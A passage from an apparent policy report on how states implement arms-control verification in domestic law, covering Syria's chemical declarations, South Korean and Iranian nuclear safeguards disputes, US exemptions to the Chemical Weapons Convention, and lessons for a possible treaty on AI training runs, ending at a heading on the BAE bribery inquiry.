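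On 15 June 2026 Syria amended its declaration to include more facilities, munitions and storage sites. Questions about the declaration had gone unresolved for more than 11 years, and Abdulghany counts 19 of the 26 as still unresolved at the end of that month. The Executive Council nevertheless restored Syria's rights in July, under an exception that members had created for its case. It also approved plans to destroy some of the newly declared stock, including materials for making a nerve agent (AP, 2026).

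No domestic penalty could have prevented Syria's false declarations. The OPCW lists Syria among the states with no reported implementing law, but even if it had copied the British Act word for word, the weapons belonged to the state. The minister would have had to send a notice to his own colleagues and then have them prosecuted for their answers. An official who gave the OPCW the true figures would have been in far more danger than one who signed the false ones. Syria had a National Authority throughout, and the false declarations came from that office.

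Punishment became possible once the government changed. CBW Events' *Documents published in August 2026* (2026) lists a Guardian report that a Syrian court had sentenced Assad to death in absentia for war crimes. The sentence came twenty months after he fled and nearly thirteen years after the false declaration.

The other remedy is international. SNHR, the group that published Abdulghany's article, argues that a deliberately falsified declaration is legally different from an incomplete one, and that systematic concealment justifies referring a state to the UN General Assembly or the Security Council under Article XII. But outsiders may not be able to tell a falsified declaration from an incomplete one until they can see the records. The OPCW called Syria's declaration inaccurate and incomplete for years, but the intact bombs were found only after the government fell.

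Domestic law would be more useful to Syria now. According to the OPCW, inspectors went to a site near Aleppo in January 2026 to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and learned that someone had removed them a month earlier, reportedly to a scrapyard. The National Authority said it had not known where they were. The new government seems to want to cooperate, but it lacked control over people and property in its own territory. A legal duty to report and preserve such items could help provide that control.

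A government that secretly trained an AI model above a treaty's limit would probably be harder to expose than Assad's government was. Sarin left residues and witnesses at Al-Lataminah, from which the OPCW could infer that a stock existed. Using an AI model leaves no comparable evidence of how it was trained. Other governments might see that a model is capable without being able to tell how much computing power was used to train it.

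## Nuclear safeguards law in South Korea and Iran

In Syria the government itself falsified declarations, but when undeclared nuclear experiments came to light in South Korea in 2004, the government said that scientists at a state institute had conducted them without its knowledge. If that is true, its oversight of nuclear research had been failing for more than twenty years. Iran raises a different problem, because its parliament passed laws in 2020 and 2025 ordering the government to cooperate less with inspectors.

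South Korea and Iran both belong to the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Member states without nuclear weapons promise not to make them and agree to checks, known as safeguards, by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

### From the treaty to the operator

The NPT leaves the details to a safeguards agreement that each state signs with the IAEA. These agreements follow a model text, INFCIRC/153, which requires a state to "establish and maintain a system of accounting for and control of" the nuclear material under safeguards. According to an IAEA article on these systems, the committee that designed the model in 1970 wanted a national organisation in each state to do as much of the preparatory work as possible. That organisation's role for uranium and plutonium is roughly that of a National Authority for chemicals, but its accounts of the material must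 balance.

Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 900 kg of uranium, receives 400 kg and ships 380 kg. According to its books, it should hold 920 kg. Staff then measure everything on the site and find 917 kg:

(900 + 400 − 380) − 917 = 3 kg.

The IAEA calls these 3 kg "material unaccounted for". Some uranium may have stuck to the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off, so officials have to judge whether measurement error could explain the gap.

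An operator who had diverted the 3 kg could alter the books to hide it, and a state that wanted the uranium could help. The IAEA therefore checks the state's figures independently. Inspectors measure a random sample of the material, compare the operator's records with the state's reports, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. They focus on the stages where a state could most easily turn the material into a bomb. The state must also give the IAEA the design of each nuclear facility, so inspectors know where material could leave it.

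As with chemicals, national law must require operators to weigh their uranium, keep records, report the figures and admit inspectors. Not every state had an office capable of enforcing this. In its strategy for 2012–2017, the IAEA was still trying to ensure that states had competent safeguards authorities.

Nuclear material accounts can balance even when a state has left uranium out of them. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run an extensive covert weapons programme, which annual IAEA inspections of its declared facilities had almost entirely missed (Congressional Research Service, 2017). Iraq had a safeguards agreement at the time. The IAEA needed more legal authority to look for undeclared activities elsewhere, so in 1997 its Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees its work, approved a model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540. States can choose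 whether to accept an additional protocol, and 148 had signed one by October 2017.

Under Article 2 of the model, a state must declare research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even if it uses no nuclear material, along with the buildings on its nuclear sites and any factories that make sensitive equipment such as centrifuge parts. Article 3 gives the state 180 days to submit its first declaration, which officials can prepare using the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004). Inspectors can then ask to visit these places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to collect dust, a method called environmental sampling. A few particles of uranium can reveal what people did in a room years earlier.

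The Model Additional Protocol is more lenient about private research. A state must declare research that it funds, authorises or controls. For enrichment research that a private company funds itself, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to provide the information. If the state had no legal power over the company, it could arguably comply by asking for the information, even if the company did not answer. An AI treaty would mostly cover private work, so it would need to omit this exception.

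### South Korea's undeclared experiments

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) is a state body whose scientists had studied lasers since the 1960s. In December 2002 the IAEA asked to visit KAERI's laser centre in Daejeon to confirm what the scientists did there. The IAEA had no right to insist, and the government refused. The government refused again in April 2003, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004).

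South Korea signed an Additional Protocol in June 1999. It took effect only on 19 February 2004, when the government notified the IAEA that it had met its own legal requirements, according to the IAEA's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement of 31 October 1975* (2004). Inspectors gained access to the laser centre the next month. Officials would not let them take samples until South Korea submitted its first declaration, and still maintained that the laser enrichment programme used no nuclear material.

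In that declaration, on 23 August 2004, the government admitted that KAERI scientists had enriched uranium in early 2000. The scientists had used 3.5 kg of natural uranium metal in three experiments, turning it into vapour and using lasers to separate out uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains 0.7% uranium-235, power reactors typically need 3% to 5%, and weapons need about 90%. The experiments produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, with an average of 10.2% uranium-235 and a maximum of 77%.

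The IAEA sent a team a week later. By November it had a list of undeclared activities that went back to 1979.

| Activity | Date | Scale | How the IAEA learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser enrichment | 2000 | 200 mg of enriched uranium | South Korea's first declaration under the Additional Protocol |
| Making uranium metal | 1980s | About 154 kg | South Korea's declaration left some of the work out, and inspections revealed it |
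| Separating plutonium | 1982 | 0.7 g of plutonium in the fuel used | Environmental samples, which South Korea explained in March 2004 |
| Chemical enrichment | 1979–1981 | 700 g of uranium powder, barely enriched | The IAEA asked about it after finding open-source information |

These amounts were far too small for a weapon. The 200 mg of uranium contained about 20 mg of uranium-235. The IAEA's rough measure of what a first bomb would need is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, more than a million times as much. For plutonium the measure is 8 kg, over ten thousand times the 0.7 g.

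The plutonium case involved false reports as well as missing ones. In 1981 scientists at a KAERI reactor in Seoul irradiated a small fuel assembly for 82 days, and in April and May 1982 they dissolved it to study how to separate the plutonium. At the end of May, South Korea told the IAEA that the assembly was still in the reactor. In 1983 it reported the assembly as discarded and never irradiated. Inspectors found two particles containing plutonium in samples from the site in 1997, but such sampling was new to the IAEA, which treated the result with caution. When the IAEA raised the matter in 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge any plutonium work. Further samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and the government admitted the experiment five months later.

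The government said it had neither known of nor authorised any of these experiments, and had discovered the laser enrichment only in June 2004. It said that only KAERI's president, Chang In Soon, had approved the laser work, which involved about 14 scientists. Chang said "We have no ambition beyond science", according to POGO's *Tensions Build as South Korea’s Nuclear Research is Made Public* (2004), a news roundup by an American watchdog group.

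Fourteen people in a laboratory could probably have hidden 200 mg of uranium from their ministry, but the government is not in a much better position if it did not know. In March 2004 its officials were still vouching for a programme that the IAEA had twice asked to see, so they either knew the truth or were repeating the institute's assurances without checking them. The state also sent the IAEA the false reports of 1982 and 1983. Whoever wrote them, the national accounting system failed to notice that an item on its books was missing.

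On 26 November 2004 the IAEA's Board of Governors closed its discussion with a short statement (IAEA, 2004). The Board called South Korea's failure to report a "serious concern", and noted that the quantities were not significant and that there was no sign the experiments had continued. It also welcomed South Korea's cooperation. By then the government had sent in missing accounting reports, opened its sites and let inspectors interview the scientists. Neither the statement nor the IAEA's report on the case mentions a prosecution, a fine or a dismissal.

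### Whether the law worked or the state escaped lightly

The Board thought that the case demonstrated "the utility of the Additional Protocol", and the timing supports that view. South Korea refused two visits when the protocol was not in force and disclosed the enrichment six months after it took effect. The protocol probably prompted the disclosure because it required South Korea to declare its research, so officials had to ask the institute what it had done with its lasers. A scientist who lied would have known that inspectors could soon take swipe samples from the walls.

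The new law produced one large disclosure, but most of the other information came from independent checks. The first evidence of plutonium came from samples that inspectors had taken years before the protocol was in force. South Korea left some of the work on uranium metal out of its first declaration, and it declared the chemical enrichment only in October, after the IAEA had asked. Even then, the IAEA could not confirm how much uranium metal the scientists had made, because they had dismantled the laboratories in 1994.

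Critics of the Board's response compare it with the treatment of Iran. The IAEA issued reports on both countries in the same week of November 2004. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) argues that South Korea had admitted to everything the IAEA found Iran to have done up to 2003. South Korea had also enriched uranium to a level that, in the commentary's view, could only indicate an interest in weapons. Yet the IAEA went on investigating Iran, while South Korea, the commentary says, did not get "even a slap on the wrist". The Board's wording mattered because Article XII of the IAEA's statute requires a finding of "non-compliance" to go to the UN Security Council, and the Board never used that term about South Korea.

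The comparison is partly valid, but the two programmes differed in scale. Iran was building an industrial enrichment plant at Natanz in 2003, while South Korea had dismantled a laboratory experiment. The point about enrichment levels is also out of date, since Iran has now made hundreds of kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%.

Leniency also had a practical justification, since a state about to file its first declaration will be more willing to include old violations if it expects a mild response. That argument applies to the laser experiments, which South Korea disclosed voluntarily, though only after refusing two visits. It is much weaker for the plutonium, which South Korea falsely reported in the 1980s, failed to acknowledge in 1999 and admitted only when the samples left it little choice. A treaty on AI training runs could make this distinction explicit by giving companies and states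 until the first deadline to declare past runs without penalty, and counting anything inspectors found afterwards as a violation.

### Kalaye Electric

While South Korea was keeping inspectors out of the laser centre, Iran was keeping them out of a workshop in Tehran. The workshop belonged to Kalaye Electric, a nominally private company with close ties to the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, the state body that runs the nuclear programme. In February 2003 the IAEA asked Iran about reports of enrichment work there. Iranian officials acknowledged that the workshop had made parts for centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, but said nobody had used nuclear material there.

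The IAEA asked to visit and take samples. Iran declined at first, arguing that such visits and sampling were obligatory only under an Additional Protocol, which it had not signed. This was a reasonable argument under the law at the time. In its June 2003 report to the Board, the IAEA accepted that Iran did not have to declare a workshop making centrifuge parts as a facility under its safeguards agreement, and it had presented its request as a matter of transparency. But if anyone had tested the centrifuges with uranium, Iran should have reported the uranium. By refusing, Iran kept inspectors from taking the samples that could have tested its statement that there was nothing to report.

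Iran let inspectors into part of the Kalaye Electric workshop in March and the rest in May, but did not allow sampling until August. By then, inspectors could see that the workshop had been considerably renovated since their first visit. The samples still contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that matched nothing in Iran's declarations. In October, Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas between 1998 and 2002.

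Iran said the highly enriched particles came from contamination on parts it had bought abroad, and the IAEA's later analysis tended to support this for most of the particles. The samples therefore proved that the declaration was false, but not that Iran had made weapons-usable uranium.

The company's private status does not seem to have shaped Iran's case. Iran disputed what it owed the IAEA, not whether it could make the company give inspectors access. A government facing the same request about a truly independent company could also have claimed that its own law gave it no right of entry, an excuse that a well-drafted implementing law removes.

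### Iranian laws that limit inspections

Iran signed an Additional Protocol on 18 December 2003, a few months after the sampling, but never ratified it. It applied the protocol voluntarily until February 2006, and again from January 2016 under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, a 2015 deal that limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions.

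In December 2020, days after the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the Iranian parliament passed a law on the country's nuclear program. According to NIAC's English translation, *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program*, Article 6 gave the government two months to stop all inspections "beyond the Safeguards Agreement", including those under the Additional Protocol, unless the remaining parties to the nuclear deal restored Iran's banking relations and oil sales. The law also ordered the atomic energy organisation to produce at least 120 kg a year of uranium enriched to 20%. Article 8 made the president and officials personally responsible for carrying out the law, and Article 9 made refusal a serious crime.

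The British Act punishes people who obstruct inspectors, whereas an Iranian official risked prosecution for admitting inspectors under the Additional Protocol after the deadline.

The law also bound a government that opposed it. President Hassan Rouhani said his administration disagreed with the bill because it would harm diplomacy, according to Press TV's *Rouhani says his admin. opposed to Majlis emergency bill on sanctions* (2020). The Washington Institute's *Iran’s New Nuclear Law* called the legislation as much theatre as reality, since parliament has a small role in Iranian foreign policy. Still, Iran stopped applying the protocol on 23 February 2021, almost exactly two months after the law took effect. Even if parliament had little power, the law could help Iran claim that it had no choice.

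Iran defended the law in a note that the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 29 January 2021* (2021). Iran argued that the American withdrawal had destroyed the balance of the deal, that paragraph 26 allowed it to stop performing its side in response, and that it would reverse the steps if the others kept their promises. The argument is fairly strong for the Additional Protocol, because Iran had never ratified it and was applying it provisionally as part of a bargain that the other side had abandoned.

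On the same day, Iran also stopped following modified Code 3.1, which requires a state to send the IAEA the design of a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. The older rule required the design only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran accepted the newer rule in 2003, and the IAEA regards it as part of the arrangements that Iran cannot change alone under its safeguards agreement. Iran therefore went further than the phrase "beyond the Safeguards Agreement" in its own law seemed to allow. It has since announced plans for new reactors without sending the IAEA early designs.

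Iran's 2025 law suspended cooperation under the safeguards agreement itself. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July President Masoud Pezeshkian signed the law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, which 221 of the 223 members of parliament present had voted for, according to JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency*. An Iranian media report, *Iran's Constitutional Council approves move to suspend cooperation with IAEA*, says that under the bill the suspension would last until Iran had full assurances about its sovereignty, the security of its nuclear sites and scientists, and its right to enrich uranium. The Supreme National Security Council, a body of senior political and military officials, would decide when these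 conditions were met.

The day after the signing, Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said that Iran remained committed to the NPT and its safeguards agreement and would channel cooperation through its Supreme National Security Council, according to The Irish Times' *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025).

The IAEA replied that a safeguards agreement cannot be suspended under any circumstances (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). Its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that national law "may create obligations domestically" but could not do so for the IAEA (Iran International, *Iran’s law on restricting IAEA work cannot bind agency, Grossi says*, 2025). Article 27 of the Vienna Convention supports him, but it only establishes that Iran is in breach, and the Iranian officials who control access to the facilities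 are still bound by domestic law.

Iran has better arguments than the 2025 law. Another state had bombed the facilities that inspectors wanted to visit, and IAEA members had resolved years earlier that such attacks violate international law. In 2026 Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". Article 61 of the Vienna Convention lets a state suspend a treaty while the destruction of something indispensable to it makes performance temporarily impossible. That might excuse Iran from taking inspectors into a collapsed tunnel, but it would hardly excuse failing to send a written report on the uranium that was in it or refusing access to undamaged laboratories.

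For a few months in 2025, Iran and the IAEA resumed some inspections despite the law. On 9 September Grossi and Araghchi signed an agreement in Cairo on how inspections would resume, and by mid-November Iran counted 11 inspections since late August. These were at the Bushehr power plant and four undamaged facilities in Tehran, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the November report in the same series. Iran still withheld its report on the bombed sites and wrote that any cooperation depended on the Supreme National Security Council.

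AI verification could face the same problem. If a foreign state sabotaged a data centre, or a secret leaked after an inspection, the home state's parliament would have a popular reason to shut inspectors out. The IAEA and Iran had to negotiate procedures for bombed sites after the bombing, when trust was lowest. An AI treaty could settle in advance which visits a state may postpone after an attack, for how long, and what it must still report in writing.

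### The position in November 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the war had not ended by mid-November. On 9 September the IAEA's Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council for failing to meet its safeguards obligations, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against it and can veto any action by the Council. A similar report in 2006 led to years of UN sanctions.

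The Board found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, the day before the first Israeli attack, over older questions about undeclared material. The Arms Control Association also describes a finding in June 2026, which it attributes to Iran's refusal of access after the strikes. The earlier finding matters for judging the 2025 law because it shows that Iran was failing to answer the IAEA's questions before the strikes.

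Inspectors visited Bushehr from 12 to 15 September 2026 but have not seen any of the bombed sites. The Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Bushehr is the only facility they have inspected since June 2025, though the IAEA's November 2025 report also lists four in Tehran. The IAEA estimates that when the first attacks began, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for as many as ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but they have not done so for 17 months.

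On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment facility at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit when the attacks began, and the IAEA still does not know the facility's location. Under modified Code 3.1, Iran would have had to send the design as soon as it decided to build, and inspectors might have known the site long before the war.

Iran told the IAEA in November that it would resume full safeguards "as soon as the relevant legal and actual conditions permit it". Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) traces the suspension to the 2025 law, but Iranian officials now mostly cite the war and American threats. AFP's *Iran says will not allow UN inspections of damaged nuclear sites* (2026) reports that Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war had permanently ended and Iran's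 conditions were met, and suggested that the IAEA wanted to see how well American weapons had worked. On 23 November a senior member of parliament said that the request to inspect the sites had no legal basis, according to Press TV's *Tehran rejects IAEA’s ‘entirely unreasonable’ inspection of bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

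## The exemptions the United States wrote into its own implementing laws

Iran's parliament limited inspections decades after Iran had accepted them, whereas the US Congress limited inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention in the law that put the treaty into effect. In 1984, Vice-President George Bush went to Geneva to propose the treaty's most intrusive check, the challenge inspection, in which one member state can ask the OPCW to inspect any site in another. In 1998, Congress gave the president the power to refuse such requests.

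### A late start

The Senate consented to ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Supporters had postponed a vote the previous September because they were unsure of winning it, according to Bowman's (2002) briefing for Congress, *Chemical Weapons Convention*. The United States ratified the treaty the next day, four days before it came into force, and US industry declarations were due by July.

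No law yet obliged American companies to supply the figures. The Senate passed a bill in May 1997, but the House of Representatives attached it to sanctions over missile technology for Iran, and President Bill Clinton vetoed the package in June 1998 because of the sanctions. In October Congress added the same text to a large spending act, and it became law as the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*. Some of the treaty's supporters had hoped to remove the exemptions when the two chambers reconciled their versions, but passing the law this way gave them no opportunity.

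Government departments then argued over who would do what until Clinton divided the work in June 1999. The Commerce Department issued its rules on 30 December 1999. The first declarations came in March 2000, more than two and a half years late, and the first inspection of an American industrial site followed that May, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2006), the Commerce office that handles the declarations.

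The companies do not seem to have caused the delay. *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the industry had supported ratification and accepted inspections but had no guidelines on how to meet its obligations.

The OPCW moved some of the inspections it had planned for American industry in 1999 to other countries, which annoyed governments whose own companies were receiving more visits, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Issues Chemical Industry Regulation*. Smithson's 1999 essay *Still Rudderless* reports that Italy, China, France and Germany were among the states that threatened to stop inspections on their territory until the United States declared its industry. The Acronym Institute reported that inspectors who could have carried out two or three industry missions a week expected only "a token rate" in the second half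 of 1999.

The delay also weakened American complaints about other countries. Several governments had filed incomplete declarations or none, and Smithson thought the American example gave them an excuse. By 2002 the United States was criticizing others, with Goldman (2002), a Commerce official, calling it lamentable that only 46% of parties had told the OPCW they had passed penal laws.

Even with rules in place, the Commerce Department planned to host only one inspection team at a time and leave at least a week between inspections, citing the protection of commercial secrets. It also said it lacked the money and staff for as many inspections as the OPCW wanted. By February 2006 it had hosted 67 inspections, just under one a month.

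### Refusals, samples and mixtures

Section 307 of the Act lets the president deny a request to inspect "any facility in the United States" after determining that the inspection "may pose a threat" to national security interests. The power covers both routine and challenge inspections. The Convention contains no right to refuse, so using the power could put the country in breach.

Clinton's officials defended the clause as standard wording that would guard against frivolous requests, or said nobody would use it. Smithson replied that the treaty already had ways to deter and punish frivolous requests. Senator Pete Domenici objected that a clause nobody meant to use would only invite other countries to write their own. The clause remains in the U.S. Code.

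The Act also forbids sending samples collected during an inspection to laboratories outside the United States. This rule began as a condition that the U.S. Senate (1997) attached to its consent. Inspectors carry portable equipment and would rarely need outside help, but an accredited laboratory abroad could identify anything they found ambiguous. Smithson argues that such laboratories mattered more because member states had already restricted what the portable equipment could do.

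American officials suggested donating a mobile laboratory to the OPCW so that samples could be fully analyzed in the United States. Smithson thought this would fail because other members would probably not approve the laboratory as inspection equipment and the OPCW had not accredited it. Governments might also doubt an American analysis of an American sample. An accredited laboratory inside the country would resolve only some of these objections.

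The third exemption covers mixtures that contain less than 10% of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80% of a Schedule 3 chemical. Nobody has to report these mixtures or accept routine inspections of them. According to Smithson, American officials and industry representatives had informally agreed with other governments on a 30% threshold for Schedule 3 chemicals.

Suppose a plant makes 1,000 tonnes a year of a solution that is half hydrogen cyanide and half water. Its 500 tonnes of hydrogen cyanide, a Schedule 3 chemical, are well above the treaty's thresholds for declaration and inspection. The plant would have to declare this production and might be inspected if the limit on mixtures were 30%, but not if it were 80%. The Act also requires companies to measure concentration by weight or by volume, whichever gives the lower figure.

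Another clause exempts unscheduled organic chemicals that form by accident and leave a factory in its waste. Bowman says that the clause was meant to spare paper manufacturers in particular, and that critics thought it would rule out an effective, unobtrusive way of taking samples.

### What Congress was protecting

The main commercial worry was that inspectors would leak trade secrets. A company that thinks inspectors leaked its secrets can sue the United States for compensation. If it makes an initial case that the information got out, the government has to disprove the claim. Critics thought the company should have to prove more. The foreign inspector responsible then faces sanctions for at least ten years. The Senate added that the United States would withhold half of its annual contribution to the OPCW if the organisation did not lift the immunity of an employee who had leaked American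 business information.

Congress also shielded companies from domestic regulators. An FBI agent must accompany every OPCW team, but employees of the environmental and workplace safety agencies may not, probably because a company would resist a treaty inspection more strongly if it could lead to a pollution case. AI companies might want similar protection, since an inspector who checks training data could find evidence of copyright or privacy violations.

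The constitutional concern was the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and businesses against unreasonable searches. Under the Act, an owner may refuse an inspection "for any reason or no reason", and the government must then obtain a warrant. For a routine inspection, the judge must issue one if officials show, among other things, that the site has to report and that the OPCW chose it properly. For a challenge inspection, officials need a criminal warrant, which requires probable cause to believe that someone has broken the law. A foreign government's suspicion may fall short of that, especially if it rests on intelligence that the government will not show to an American court.

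The Act also bars the government from making consent to inspections a condition of its contracts, so it cannot use contract terms to avoid the warrant procedure at defence companies.

These protections differ in how far they conflict with the treaty. The Convention lets a state take its constitutional rules on searches into account when it gives access to a challenged site, so the warrant requirement has some basis in the text. Compensation does not restrict inspectors. The president's power to refuse an inspection is much harder to defend, because it lets the government block one even if the owner consents or a judge would issue a warrant.

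It is also hard to reconcile with what the Senate expected of other parties. The Senate's conditions state that the Convention serves American interests only if every party is in "strict compliance", and they direct the president to seek a challenge inspection urgently if another party's violation threatens national security.

The pressure for these exemptions came from members of Congress. In the Congressional Record for 1997, one senator asks for "as much protection as possible" for government facilities and businesses. The industry does not seem to have asked for the exemptions. Smithson credits the chemical manufacturers with consistent support for the treaty, and *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* says that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had also accepted its verification measures. A legislature can therefore add exemptions even when a treaty's negotiators have satisfied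 the companies.

Legislators would probably be stricter about AI than about chemicals. A ban on sending a model's weights abroad would be easy to defend, because a copy of the weights is the product itself, while a chemical sample only reveals something about a product. Drafters of an AI treaty should assume that tests will take place in the home state. The parties should agree in advance whose equipment the inspectors will use and who will certify it, because the mobile laboratory shows how difficult that is to arrange afterwards.

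### Whether other countries copied the exemptions

There is some evidence that other countries followed the American example. India's *Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000*, passed less than two years after the American act, lets the government deny a request to inspect a chemical weapons production facility if it considers the inspection to be against India's national security or economic interests. This exemption is broader than the American one because it includes economic interests, but it applies to only one kind of facility. The Act, which took effect in July 2005, does not cite American law, so India may have reached the idea independently.

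According to Smithson, two countries told José Bustani, then head of the OPCW, that they would copy the ban on sending samples abroad. She does not name them, and a promise to copy a rule is weaker evidence than a statute.

Smithson gives more specific examples of other countries imitating the United States during inspections. American officials had limited the number of munitions that inspectors could tag for sampling and had refused to let them weigh containers of chemical agent. Russia and South Korea later gave almost the same reasons as the Americans for restricting tagging and sampling, and India objected to weighing equipment. Smithson relied partly on anonymous interviews and was campaigning to have the exemptions removed, so her account may overstate American influence.

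Some governments also weakened inspections without an American example to follow. Germany, France and Japan pushed for a rule that lets the host government photocopy inspectors' notebooks, and the member states adopted it in May 1997, well before Congress passed its law. Smithson regards the rule as a serious threat to candid reporting. Many states probably wanted less intrusive inspections anyway, and the American exemptions made it harder for Washington to object.

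### Penalties and the Bond case

The Act punishes a company that does not report, but its list of reporting offences does not include false reports. For those, prosecutors would have to use the general federal law against false statements to the government. The table gives the amounts in force when the Act passed.

| Conduct | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Wilfully failing to keep a record or submit a report | $5,000 civil penalty, a year in prison, or both |
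| Wilfully obstructing an inspection | $25,000 civil penalty for each day, a year in prison, or both |
| Knowingly making a false statement, under general federal law | Five years in prison |
| Leaking a company's confidential information, for US officials | Five years in prison |

An official who leaks a company's information therefore risks five times as long in prison as an executive who hides a plant from the OPCW. British law punishes leaking and lying equally. The word "wilfully" in the US law also makes late reports hard to punish, because a company can say it forgot. India's Act is stricter on false reports, since it forbids any statement that a person has reasonable cause to believe is untrue.

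Little public evidence shows how often the United States has used these penalties against companies. In 2004 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed new rules partly to "address compliance shortcomings", which suggests that some firms were not meeting their duties. The Act requires an annual report on inspections that covers possible industrial espionage, misconduct by inspectors, lost trade secrets and disrupted inspections in other countries. It does not require the report to cover violations by American companies or refusals by the president.

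The best-known prosecution under the Act did not involve a company. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread irritant chemicals on a friend's car door, mailbox and door handle after learning that her husband had made the friend pregnant. The friend suffered a minor thumb burn. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the section that, according to the Justice Department's *Brief for the United States*, makes it unlawful to knowingly "develop, produce, otherwise acquire" or transfer a chemical weapon.

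In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine Supreme Court justices ruled for Bond. Six held that Congress had not clearly shown that it meant the Act to cover an ordinary local assault, which the states normally prosecute. The other three thought the Act covered her conduct and was unconstitutional to that extent. The majority left open whether a treaty can give Congress powers it would otherwise lack.

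The ruling probably matters little for declarations, because Congress can already regulate companies that trade across state lines, as the large AI developers do. But an AI law should still define clearly whom it covers, because courts may read broad wording narrowly. That includes any law that borrows from the Act, which one draft AI agreement cites as a precedent.

### The American Additional Protocol

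The United States signed its Additional Protocol in June 1998, although the NPT does not require the five states it recognises as having nuclear weapons to accept any safeguards. By volunteering, the United States could show other countries that its own nuclear industry would accept similar checks. The Senate consented in March 2004, Congress passed an implementing act in December 2006, and the protocol took effect in January 2009.

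This took more than ten years, but unlike with the chemical treaty, the United States passed its implementing law before completing ratification, so it never owed the IAEA declarations that it had no power to collect from companies. The act, like the chemical one, relies on the owner's consent or a warrant.

The American protocol adds a national security exclusion to the model text. The United States can keep activities of "direct national security significance", and the locations and information associated with them, out of its declarations and away from inspectors. The government decides what qualifies. Unlike the presidential refusal in the chemical law, this exclusion is part of the agreement, which the IAEA's Board approved, so using it is not a breach.

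The protocol also provides for managed access, which lets the host control what inspectors see during a visit. Staff might cover equipment, switch off screens or choose the inspectors' route. The model text allows this to protect commercial secrets, safety and information that could help others make weapons, as long as inspectors can still establish that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity. The American version extends managed access to activities of national security significance.

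The exclusion does little harm to the IAEA's work, because nobody expects the agency to show that the United States has no nuclear weapons. In an AI treaty that limited every party's training runs, the same clause could hide the most important runs, including any that a private company carried out for the military. Other governments would at least know about a refused inspection, whereas an excluded data centre might never appear in a declaration. The parties could reduce this problem by requiring each state to declare how many sites it had excluded and how much computing power they contained, without giving their locations.

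## How Britain and Germany treated violations by BAE Systems and Volkswagen

Other governments can at least read the exemptions that Congress wrote into American law. A state can also protect a company without a legal exemption, by dropping an investigation or never starting one. There are few public cases under the chemical and nuclear treaties in which a government had to choose between its obligations and a large private company at home, so better evidence comes from other fields.

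BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms manufacturer, came under investigation for bribery in Saudi Arabia. Volkswagen, Germany's largest carmaker, sold millions of diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Neither case involved an arms treaty, and foreign inspectors had no right to enter either company, so the cases cannot show how well international inspections work. BAE's case does show how a government behaved when keeping its word to other states would have harmed its own interests, and Volkswagen's shows how closely a national authority checked a company important to the country's economy. Both cases became famous because enforcement failed, so they are a poor guide to how often enforcement fails.

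### A treaty that forbids weighing economic interests

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its Anti-Bribery Convention in 1997. Each party must make it a crime to bribe foreign officials to win business. By 2007, 36 countries had ratified it (OECD 2007). Like the Chemical Weapons Convention, the convention binds states and relies on their laws to reach companies.

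Every party to the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention has a reason to be lenient, because a state that prosecutes its own exporter may cause it to lose the contract to a foreign competitor. Article 5 therefore provides that investigations and prosecutions "shall not be influenced by considerations of national economic interest", by the effect on relations with another state or by who the suspects are. It does not mention national security, and the argument over BAE was largely about that omission.

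The Convention has no inspectors. Its parties review each other's laws and enforcement through a Working Group on Bribery, which sends questionnaires, visits the country under review and publishes its findings.

Britain ratified the Convention in December 1998 and maintained that its existing laws, from 1889 and 1906, already covered bribery abroad. The working group disagreed, and in 2001 Parliament amended the old offences to cover it explicitly. They were still hard to use, as the OECD's *United Kingdom* (2008), the working group's special report on Britain, explains.

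### How the Saudi inquiry ended

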